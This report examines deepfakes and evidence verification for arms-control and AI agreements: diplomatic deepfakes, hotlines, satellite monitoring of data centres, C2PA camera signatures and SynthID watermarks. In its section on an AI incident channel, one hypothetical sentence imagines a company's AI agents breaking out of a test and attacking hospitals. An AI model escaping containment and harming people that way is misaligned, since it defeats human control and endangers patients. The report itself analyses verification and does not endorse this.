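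The most recent pair of videos was made to start a quarrel between India and Russia. On 1 November 2026 the Indian news agency ANI posted footage of S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, talking in Atlanta about a G20 meeting and efforts to limit attacks on shipping, grain exports and energy in the war in Ukraine. In an altered version, he appeared to complain that a Russian minister had sarcastically told India to settle its own conflict with China first. A second fake showed Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, saying that trade gave India no right to interfere in Russian foreign policy. K (2026), in *Deepfakes of Indian and Russian Foreign Affairs Ministers Go Viral*, exposed the first fake by finding the ANI original with a reverse image search. Detection software also flagged its audio as synthetic.

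India's foreign ministry called the Lavrov video fake on 3 November, and the Russian embassy also disowned it, according to webindia123's *Delhi Police registers FIR over doctored video of Russian FM* (2026). Delhi police opened a criminal case over the sharing of the video from the account of Prashant Bhushan, a prominent lawyer, who had described the exchange as a "tight slap" against the Indian government. The alleged offences include forgery, public mischief and defamation.

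So an Indian citizen faced the legal consequence, and relations between the two countries seem to have been unaffected. Both governments wanted to stop the story from spreading. If Moscow had wanted a quarrel with India, its embassy could have said nothing for a week.

### How governments authenticate formal messages

Nuclear powers solved much of this problem decades ago by not relying on voices or faces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the next year. It carried text over teleprinters rather than voice. Each side encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters and delivered matching tapes in advance to the other capital through its embassy. A message that decrypted into sensible text almost certainly came from someone who had one of those tapes. Operators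 also exchanged test messages every hour so they would soon notice a broken line.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine business, one in Washington and one in Moscow, with staff on duty day and night. The centres exchange notifications in fixed formats. Before launching a long-range ballistic missile, for example, a country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. Under the New START treaty the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A fixed format is quick to translate, and a missing entry is obvious. It also leaves an impostor little room to improvise, because the form has no field for open-ended questions.

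Governments can combine several ways of checking a sender:

| Method | What the recipient does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line | Accepts formal messages only from equipment installed for the purpose | An intruder or a disloyal employee uses the equipment |
| Call-back | Hangs up and rings a number obtained earlier | An attacker diverts the call, or nobody answers |
| Shared codes | Asks the caller for a code that the two sides exchanged in advance | Somebody steals or copies the list of codes |
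| Digital signature | Checks the message against a public key received in person | A thief uses the secret key, or resends an old message that the owner really signed |

A date and a serial number inside each signed message prevent an impostor from passing off an old message as new. An American president ordering a nuclear strike already proves his identity to the Pentagon with a code from a card, because even in the 1960s officials did not want to rely on recognising his voice for that decision.

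None of these safeguards covered Cardin or the foreign ministers whom the Rubio impersonator contacted. Much of diplomacy consists of informal calls and texts, which ministers prefer. The simplest protection is to routinely call back through the other ministry's switchboard before discussing anything important.

### What an AI incident channel would need

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 would have to carry both denials and warnings. If a recording circulated of a Chinese general ordering an attack on American data centres, Beijing would want to tell Washington at once that it was fake. If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and started attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington would want to explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

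To do either within minutes, duty officers at both ends would need a first notice written in advance and the authority to send it without waiting for a minister. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned everyone in the state of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

A denial could include a copy of the disputed recording and its hash, so that both governments know they are discussing the same file. The copy is needed because reposting a video usually changes its hash. A warning would have to state when the incident began, which systems are involved, whether anyone has stopped it and what the recipient should do to protect itself.

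The officers would also need a quick, authenticated way to reach AI companies, which will often be the only ones who know what happened. In the prank on OpenAI, a fake Ukrainian official reached the company's national security staff through an introduction, and a fake American official might do the same during an emergency.

Regular use also matters. The United States and China have no equivalent of those 25,000 notifications, and existing lines can go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call. Scheduled tests and routine notices would at least make silence on the line unusual.

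How far the recipient should believe an authenticated message depends on what it is about. A signed denial that a general issued a threat is strong evidence that the threat was fake, because a government that wants to frighten its rival has little to gain by immediately disowning the threat. A denial of a treaty violation is much weaker evidence. If compliant hosts always deny cheating and guilty ones deny it 95% of the time, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers a 10% suspicion of cheating only to about 9.5%.

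A government's warning that it has lost control of an AI system is more believable because governments are usually reluctant to admit this. But a state could launch a cyberattack deliberately and blame a runaway AI. A useful warning would therefore include details that the recipient can check, such as the network addresses of the attacking machines, which should match the recipient's own logs.

### Lin's argument about nuclear escalation

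Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford, thinks AI-made falsehoods could help to start a nuclear war. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, he notes that language models let many more people produce convincing false material, in enormous volumes and with little expertise. In a crisis, analysts would have to treat every plausible report as potentially meaningful, according to the passages in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026). The volume of reports would overload them and leave leaders less time to decide. A false report of a very unlikely event could then trigger a drastic decision. Lin's three hypothetical scenarios involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe, according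 to Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 23rd 2026* (2026).

The psychology comes from Lin's earlier work with Jablanski and Trinkunas. In *Retweets to Midnight*, they imagine the Cuban missile crisis with social media. Kennedy had days to deliberate in private before announcing that the missiles were there. If pictures of the missile sites had gone viral and the public had demanded action, he might have had to decide in a hurry, and people under time pressure tend to rely on intuition.

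None of the deepfakes described above put nuclear forces on alert. That is weak evidence against Lin, because most of them appeared outside an acute crisis and were quickly denied. Lin also makes a stronger claim, that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. No publicly known case shows this, which counts against the claim.

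The cases without AI support him better. The 2008 call moved a nuclear-armed state's air force during a crisis by exploiting the kind of haste and fear he describes. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fabricated news story in which a former Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said publicly that the story was false. Governments were therefore already vulnerable to a phone call and a badly written web page before AI improved the forgeries.

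AI mainly increases the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one fake message in a crisis has a 1% chance of provoking a serious mistake. Fifty independent fakes would then have about a 40% chance of provoking at least one. Real attempts would not be independent, because officials who have seen through ten fakes look harder at the eleventh. They may also start to doubt genuine messages, including a rival's attempt to calm the crisis, which would create a different danger.

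The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest there has been to a test under Lin's conditions. A deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) criticizes both countries for not having set up a way to check suspected AI content with each other. Even so, the two armies' directors of military operations, who already had a hotline and knew whom to call, arranged a ceasefire by telephone on 10 May.

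Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, offers Russia's "dirty bomb" campaign of October 2022 as a reason to take Lin's scenarios seriously. Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a conventional bomb packed with radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose account Drollette summarises, argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a nuclear weapon himself. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to make the claim. These calls were authentic, so no signature or code would have shown that the claim was false. One photograph that the Russian foreign ministry published as evidence was an old picture from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency. Ukraine invited IAEA inspectors to the sites Russia had named, and they found no sign of undeclared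 nuclear work.

Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information*, also point out limits to what disinformation can do. False stories leave the military balance between states unchanged, and they can harm the state that spreads them. In one of their examples, from arms control, Russian official sources spread a false story that American missile defences in Poland and Romania could be converted to fire nuclear missiles at the Russian leadership. According to Jablanski and colleagues, Russia's own negotiators came to believe the story and cited it as proof that the United States was breaking its agreements.

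## Satellite images and other public evidence

A monitor looking for a data centre that a host has not declared usually starts with satellite images. Some governments have spy satellites, but everyone else relies on open-source evidence, meaning publicly available material such as commercial satellite images, press photographs and social media posts.

### From the satellite to the analyst

Several parties handle a commercial satellite image before anyone draws a conclusion from it. A customer orders a picture of a particular place, or the operator routinely photographs whole regions. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The satellite sends its data to a ground station. The operator's software then corrects the geometry,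 adds the time and coordinates, and archives the image. Customers download it directly or through a reseller. The process can be quick. In January 2026 Vantor, an American operator formerly called Maxar, photographed the venue of its sales meeting and had the picture on its customer portal 13 minutes later, according to Werner (2026), in *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes*.

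Satellite imaging can go wrong at every step. A government can stop others from ordering a picture. In October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The satellite's operator can delay an image or refuse to release it. An intruder in the operator's systems could change the pixels or the coordinates, though there seems to be no public case of this.

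Analysts can also misread a genuine image. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council satellite pictures of an Iraqi munitions depot. He said that a truck beside a bunker was a decontamination vehicle, kept there in case of an accident, and that its presence was a sign the bunker held chemical weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, replied nine days later that the activity at the site could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American search teams found no chemical weapons stockpile.

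Most forgers tamper with satellite images after they have reached the public. Anyone can take a screenshot from Google Earth, edit it and post it with a false caption. The screenshot has none of the information that would link it to a satellite.

### What a data centre looks like from above

A large data centre is hard to hide during construction. Building one takes many months, and the site needs an electrical substation, a high-voltage line or a row of gas turbines. It also needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors or on the roof, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A monitor who counts the cooling units and identifies their make and model can therefore estimate the maximum power the site could use.

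From the power, the monitor can estimate the computing capacity. Suppose a site can supply and cool 100 megawatts, and each AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. That is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. The site could then run about 71,000 chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and achieves 40% of that in practice, 90 days of work comes to

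71,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is about twice the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required US companies to report a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the monitor would learn only that the site was capable of such a run. The chips might have spent the 90 days answering customers' questions, or the halls might be half empty. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so an estimate that assumes older chips could be several times too low.

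Heat can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, flew over the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis and counted 35 gas turbines. The city's mayor said that only 15 were on. The group then took thermal pictures, which showed at least 33 giving off heat. A treaty monitor would check a declaration in much the same way, though these pictures were taken from an aircraft in a country that allows such flights.

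Even a thermal camera would not reveal what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think measurements of the chips' power consumption would also be a poor guide to what they were computing if a state tried to disguise it. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. A cheating state could spread one training run over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart think monitors might have to worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips. On the figures above, such a site would draw 7 megawatts, about as much as a good-sized factory, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Satellite images are therefore better for watching declared sites and noticing very large undeclared ones than for ruling out small ones.

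### Flight MH17 and the India–Pakistan fighting

Satellite evidence can be faked without AI. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Four days later Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the move on 17 July. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with dated images on Google Earth and found that the vegetation and marks on the ground matched an earlier date. Specialists criticised Bellingcat's software analysis of the pixels as unreliable, but the comparison with other images was much harder to dispute.

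That November, a Russian state television channel broadcast a purported satellite image of a fighter jet firing at the airliner. Bloggers traced part of the background to an old Google Earth picture, and the airliner was far too large for the landscape beneath it.

After India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, people circulated images as evidence of damage to Indian air bases. The open-source analyst Damien Symon found that someone had added dark spots to a picture of the base at Adampur to look like craters. A picture of another base, at Naliya, was genuine and would have passed a forgery detector, but the "damage" in it was the shadow of a cloud.

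### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first two weeks, the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Some showed missile strikes on Tel Aviv that never happened and an American aircraft carrier on fire. Most were not satellite images. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the AI fakes it studied served pro-Iranian propaganda.

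The best-known fake satellite image came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, found that the pictures showed an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture was a Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape and the debris had repeating patterns. A simpler clue, noted by Chopra in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, was that a row of cars stood in exactly the same places in the authentic and manipulated pictures. The post had more than 950,000 views when DW checked it.

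Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet and the European company Airbus showed damage there. A monitor who exposed the fake would have been wrong to conclude that the base was intact.

Another forger impersonated MizarVision, a satellite-intelligence firm in Shanghai that publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. In January 2026 the forger opened an account on X with the company's logo and a stated location of "Chinatown, Portland". The account posted a black-and-white picture of burning oil tanks at Ras Laffan in Qatar. The tank layout was real, but the smoke plumes were nearly identical copies of one another. MizarVision had already announced in February that any account using its name on X was an impostor. A monitor who received pictures directly from the company would know their source, but people on X saw only a watermark, which anyone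 can paste.

These fakes were cheap to make, and investigators exposed them partly because the forgers had altered public images. A state with its own satellites could start from an image it had never released, leaving investigators no public original to find. It would also know better what bomb damage looks like from orbit. Fact-checkers list only the fakes they detect, so a successful fake of this kind would not appear in their lists.

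Professional suppliers passed on fakes too. The magazine Der Spiegel removed several photographs from its coverage of Iran because they were very likely AI-generated. The photographs came from the agency SalamPix and entered German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other affected outlets included Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them as such. Editors generally rely on agencies to check the photographs they license, and here each company in the chain seems to have relied on the one before. A treaty body that buys images through resellers could make the same mistake.

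Some people also dismissed genuine pictures. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS as saying that Iranian opposition media and accounts abroad called authentic images of the victims fake, with comments such as "the lighting is too good". *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a similar accusation against a genuine New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran, taken by a photojournalist. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had slowed his investigators down but had not changed how they work.

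News organisations still succeeded in investigating the school strike, using satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school and videos to identify an American Tomahawk missile. President Trump denied American involvement, but a US military investigation later concluded that the United States was responsible, according to *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), an article from the website Storybench that the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted and updated.

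### Genuine images withheld

Within a week of the strike, fresh satellite images became much harder to get. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. The delay did not yet cover Iran, according to an AFP report on the website Space War. On 11 March Planet extended it to two weeks and added Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April Planet told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). It backdated the hold to about 9 March and said it would release some images case by case. Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases and restricted who could obtain others, but it said the US government had not asked it to.

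The stated purpose was to stop Iran from using the images to aim at American and allied forces. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's images, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold was needed. He guessed that embarrassment over what open-source work had revealed drove the decision.

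American law allows the government to order licensed satellite companies to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it. Since 2020, any such order has had to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. The government can avoid that limit by asking companies to withhold images voluntarily, and companies that depend on government contracts have a strong reason to agree.

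*250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reports that in early July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. But the United States resumed its attacks on 7 July, and on 13 July the European Union agreed, at American request, to delay some of its public satellite data. According to Geoawesome, the delay is 24 hours and applies to data from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites over one area in the Gulf of Oman. *Images satellites : l’UE confirme des restrictions* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that an investigation documented a similar delay over Gaza and the West Bank.

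*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from the American reseller Apollo Mapping, says that by October the areas where sellers could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk significantly. But at the end of November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting Middle East images at Washington's request, and that the limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

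### Whether the restrictions would harm treaty monitoring

A two-week delay is tolerable for much of what an AI agreement would cover, because a 100-megawatt data centre takes longer than that to build. Even after the hold that lasted from spring to July, a monitor could have gone back through the archive to work out when a substation appeared. The restrictions also had little effect on the exposure of the Tehran Times fake, since the Google Earth image behind it was a year old and still public.

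Buyers also found other suppliers. Investigators turned to Airbus, to South Korean and South American satellites and to Copernicus, the European Union's public programme. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reports that European firms have won new business from energy traders, insurers, shipping companies and news organisations. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas.

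Delays in releasing satellite images do more harm when events move quickly. If a host trucked chips out of a hall the week before an inspection, a monitor would want that week's images in time to ask where the trucks had gone. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because people are still arguing over what happened. Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, said in the Storybench article that delay mainly lowers the certainty investigators can reach quickly. Meanwhile, a fake can circulate with no new genuine image to compare it with. Sentinel-2 images are only a partial substitute for Vantor's. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels cover ten metres of ground, compared with about 30 centimetres for Vantor's best images, so they can show a new building but not the cooling units on its roof.

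A government that asks companies to withhold images may itself be a party to the agreement. The United States would be a main party to any serious AI agreement, and in 2026 its government persuaded American companies to withhold images, including some of damage to its own bases. It could make the same request about its own data centres and justify it as protection against sabotage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to impede verification. This did not help third countries that wanted to buy images. An AI agreement could go further and forbid parties from asking companies to withhold images of declared sites, perhaps with a short delay allowed for sites near a war.

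The restrictions would make little difference to the United States' and China's own judgements. Each controls its own satellites, from ordering an image to analysing it, so it can be fairly sure that nobody has tampered with its pictures. Persuading others is harder, because they cannot inspect that process and may remember Powell's mistaken claim about a truck. Publishing the best images would reveal how good the satellites are, so governments often release degraded versions, which are easier to fake and to dismiss.

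Smaller states, international bodies and the public are much more exposed. The IAEA, for instance, buys commercial images and also accepts images from its members. Kelevitch (2026) finds in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that Saudi Arabia owns only two dedicated Earth-observation satellites, both launched in 2018. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that the US government cannot switch off. But they were a joint venture with a Finnish company, and Kelevitch notes that Finland is subject to European export controls. Pakistan launched five satellites in 16 months, all on Chinese rockets. Few countries can become fully independent this way. A treaty body would probably do better to sign contracts with companies in several rival countries, so that no one government could cut off its supply.

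### Checking an image against other evidence

The Washington Post showed how this can work even when the source is hostile. In May 2026 it used satellite images of damage to American bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Its reporters located 128 of them and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images, according to Kelevitch. They also overlaid the Iranian images on the latest Planet images they could get. The Iranian images appeared to be genuine. The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. The Iranian set was incomplete, though. In older Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images did not show.

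A coarse image was useful here because it came from an operator with no stake in Iran's story. For an alleged secret data centre, a monitor could combine several such checks:

| Check | What it can confirm | What a forger would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| A second optical image, from an operator the monitor chooses | The building is there, and looks the same from another angle | The archives of a second company |
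| Radar, which works at night and through cloud | A solid structure of the right size and shape | Radar echoes before and after construction |
| Thermal images | Equipment is giving off heat | A pattern of heat that fits the claimed power use |
| Grid records and permits | The site has a supply large enough for the chips | Documents at the utility and the regulator |

The forger would also have to get the date right. Shadows depend on the time and season, and the orbits of commercial satellites are public, so anyone can check whether the satellite was overhead at the stated time. Snow, crops and parked cars would have to match other pictures from that week. Faking one image is easy, but making it fit a dozen records held by different parties is much harder, especially if the forger doesn't know which ones the monitor will consult.

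A monitor can sometimes detect a fake picture just by comparing it with another image of the same place. When pictures circulated of the main terminal on fire during a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, Vantor compared them with its own satellite images and found that they were fake. Invisible watermarks and content signatures can help identify a file's origin, but this comparison works even when the file has neither.

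In the earlier example, the chance that the host was cheating was 66% after an image passed a forgery detector. If the monitor instead orders its own picture of the site, and this check confirms every genuine image but wrongly confirms one forgery in fifty, the chance rises to about 72%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from innocent buildings that look like data centres from the outside, so a second exterior photograph will not resolve it.

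These checks work less well against a host that hides a real site. It could put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, where heavy power use would be expected, and cool them with river water instead of rooftop fans. The heat from 100 megawatts would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second by only about a quarter of a degree once the water had mixed. A thermal satellite might detect the warmer water near the outlet, but the monitor would need a reason to look there.

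## Signatures, watermarks and detectors for images and recordings

Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a building, so a monitor often has to judge an indoor photograph from the file alone. Some cameras digitally sign each picture as they take it, and some AI generators put a hidden mark in everything they produce. If a file has neither, detection software can estimate whether AI made it.

### How a camera signs a picture

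The main standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes a signed record called a manifest, which is normally stored inside the file. The camera holds a secret key and a certificate. The certificate is an issuer's signed statement that the matching public key belongs to, say, a Sony camera.

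When a photographer takes a picture, the camera records a few facts, such as the time and the device. It hashes the image and each fact, then signs the list of hashes. If anyone later changes a fact, its hash changes and the signature check fails, according to the anonymous explainer site imgkey.

If an editor then crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest. This manifest records the crop and the new image's hash, refers to the first manifest, and carries the program's signature. A monitor can follow the manifests back to the camera, recomputing the hashes, checking each signature and confirming that each certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

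A program that doesn't support the standard will usually break this chain or drop it. C2PA therefore also allows a looser link through a fingerprint or watermark that survives moderate changes, which can help someone find a lost manifest in a database. The looser link is riskier for a treaty body, because a fingerprint that still matches after an image is compressed might also match after someone edits two cooling units out of a picture of a roof.

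A signature also can't show that the scene was real. The simplest way to fake a scene is to photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* has a 3D check that can distinguish a solid subject from a flat display, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still photographs.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how, within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The camera can merge two exposures into one picture, and it let the user choose an existing file on the memory card as the first. Horshack inserted a card with a picture taken by another Z6 III, which had no signing certificate. He took the second exposure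 with the lens cap on, so it added only black. The camera signed the result, which passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group.

Horshack then used Google's Gemini to make an image of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign it too. Nikon suspended the service. Later in September, it emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reprints the email.

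The pug image still passed after that because checking tools did not, by default, look up whether an issuer had withdrawn a certificate, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). When Horshack forced the lookup, the image failed. Cameras that already had certificates could also keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service.

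The cryptography had worked as designed, and the signature correctly showed that a particular Z6 III had signed the file, but the file was a false record of what had been in front of the lens. Fixing the problem removed the proof from genuine photographs signed in those weeks as well as from the false pug image, so a host could publicise a similar flaw to discredit a real picture. Almost a year later the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

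### Why a missing signature means so little

Most cameras and phones in use don't sign their pictures. When a file does start out with a manifest, that metadata often disappears by accident, and anyone can easily remove it (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind, 2025). There is no reliable recent figure for the share of platforms that keep manifests. In a related test in October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

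Suppose 1% of the genuine photographs a monitor receives have a valid signature and no fakes do. A missing signature is then only 1.01 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photograph (100% versus 99%), so it should hardly affect the monitor's judgement. Someone who secretly photographs a data centre also has good reason to delete the manifest, because it might help the host trace the camera.

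A valid signature is much more informative, but its value depends on how often forgers obtain one. If one fake in 2,000 gets a signature through a flaw like Nikon's, a signature is 20 times as likely on a genuine photograph as on a fake, which makes it good evidence but well short of proof.

### Certificate issuers that rivals could accept

The C2PA coalition decides which certificate issuers to trust through a list that is separate from the C2PA standard. According to the site imgkey, members have discussed hard cases, such as a government that insists on issuing certificates only to journalists it has licensed, or an issuer that suffers a break-in and disputes when to withdraw its certificates. The site reports that none of these has caused a public crisis yet.

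A treaty between rivals would raise harder cases, because an issuer must obey the law of the country where it operates. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in.

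A government that could compel an issuer could obtain a certificate for a camera that doesn't exist and use it to sign fakes. It could also have a real camera's certificate withdrawn just before an embarrassing photograph came out. Each side would therefore want issuers that the other couldn't compel, and the two sides might end up with no trusted issuers in common. Something similar happened on the web after Western issuers stopped serving some Russian websites in 2022. Russia set up a national issuer, which the main Western browsers don't trust.

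One remedy is to require several independent signatures. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, an addition to the C2PA standard, lets a named person or organisation sign a file separately from the device, and a file can carry any number of these signatures. If a treaty required signatures backed by issuers in three countries, and each issuer had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be 1 in 8,000. But a co-signer who receives a picture an hour after it was taken can vouch only for the file, not for what the camera was pointed at, so a faked picture could still carry three honest signatures. Two cameras of different makes pointed at the same scene would give better protection.

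Public append-only logs help expose certificates that an issuer creates in secret. They came into use on the web in response to a 2011 break-in at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar, where intruders created a false certificate for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers such as Chrome now reject a website's certificate unless public logs have recorded it. The log operator regularly publishes a hash that depends on every earlier entry, so nobody can delete or backdate an entry unnoticed. In 2015 Google discovered from the logs that the issuer Symantec had created certificates for google.com without permission.

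A camera maker could similarly check the log for certificates issued to cameras it never made. The log would not help if a government forced the maker to sign false pictures with a real camera's key. A dishonest operator might also show different versions of the log to different people, so each government would need to keep its own copy and compare it with the other governments' copies.

### Watermarks from cooperating generators

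SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is a watermark for images, video and audio that AI has made or edited. After a generator produces an image, a neural network called an encoder makes small, invisible changes to its pixels. A matching decoder later scores the file for the pattern of these changes and reports a watermark if the score is above a set threshold. Because the mark is in the pixels, it survives a screenshot that would remove a C2PA manifest.

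Gowal and colleagues tested a version of the SynthID watermark that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographic images and 30 kinds of edit, including compression, added noise and changes to colour or shape. With the threshold set so that about one unmarked image in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the harshest ones. The next best system found 83% after the harshest edits.

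These results are excellent, but they come from the developer and mostly measure whether the mark survives ordinary handling. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they tried instead to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

In early October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for SynthID watermarks. The site recognises marks from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple is due to join them (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google warns that a file with no detectable mark may still be AI-made, and that in very rare cases the site finds a mark in a file that never had one.

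A forger can avoid the watermark by using a generator that doesn't add it. SynthID works as a separate step after generation, so a state that runs its own model can skip it.

A host could also use the watermark to discredit genuine evidence. It could ask Gemini to make a trivial edit to a real leaked photograph, then circulate the edited copy, which would carry the mark. Google's site would report the watermark. According to the site, a watermark means that AI probably generated *or edited* the file, but the site doesn't show which part of an image AI changed. If the host claimed that the whole picture was fake, the monitor would need an earlier copy without the mark to answer it.

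A treaty body might not want to send confidential evidence to an American company at all. Google deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a fingerprint of each one for 24 hours, and its terms forbid bulk checks by software. The treaty body could ask for its own copy of the decoder, but a member state with access to that copy could use it to test and revise fakes until they passed.

### Detectors on unfamiliar generators

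Detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in their output. Developers train detectors on large sets of real and fake images, and the detector then gives each new file a score. The user chooses a cut-off and treats files that score above it as fake.

Detectors work best on generators like those they were trained on. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested twelve detectors, some of them retrained versions of others, on 33 generators that were missing from the study's own training data. One detector was 99.7% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator, but only 76.3% accurate on images from GPT-Image-2, a much newer OpenAI generator. Across all twelve detectors, accuracy on GPT-Image-2 ranged from 49% to 76%.

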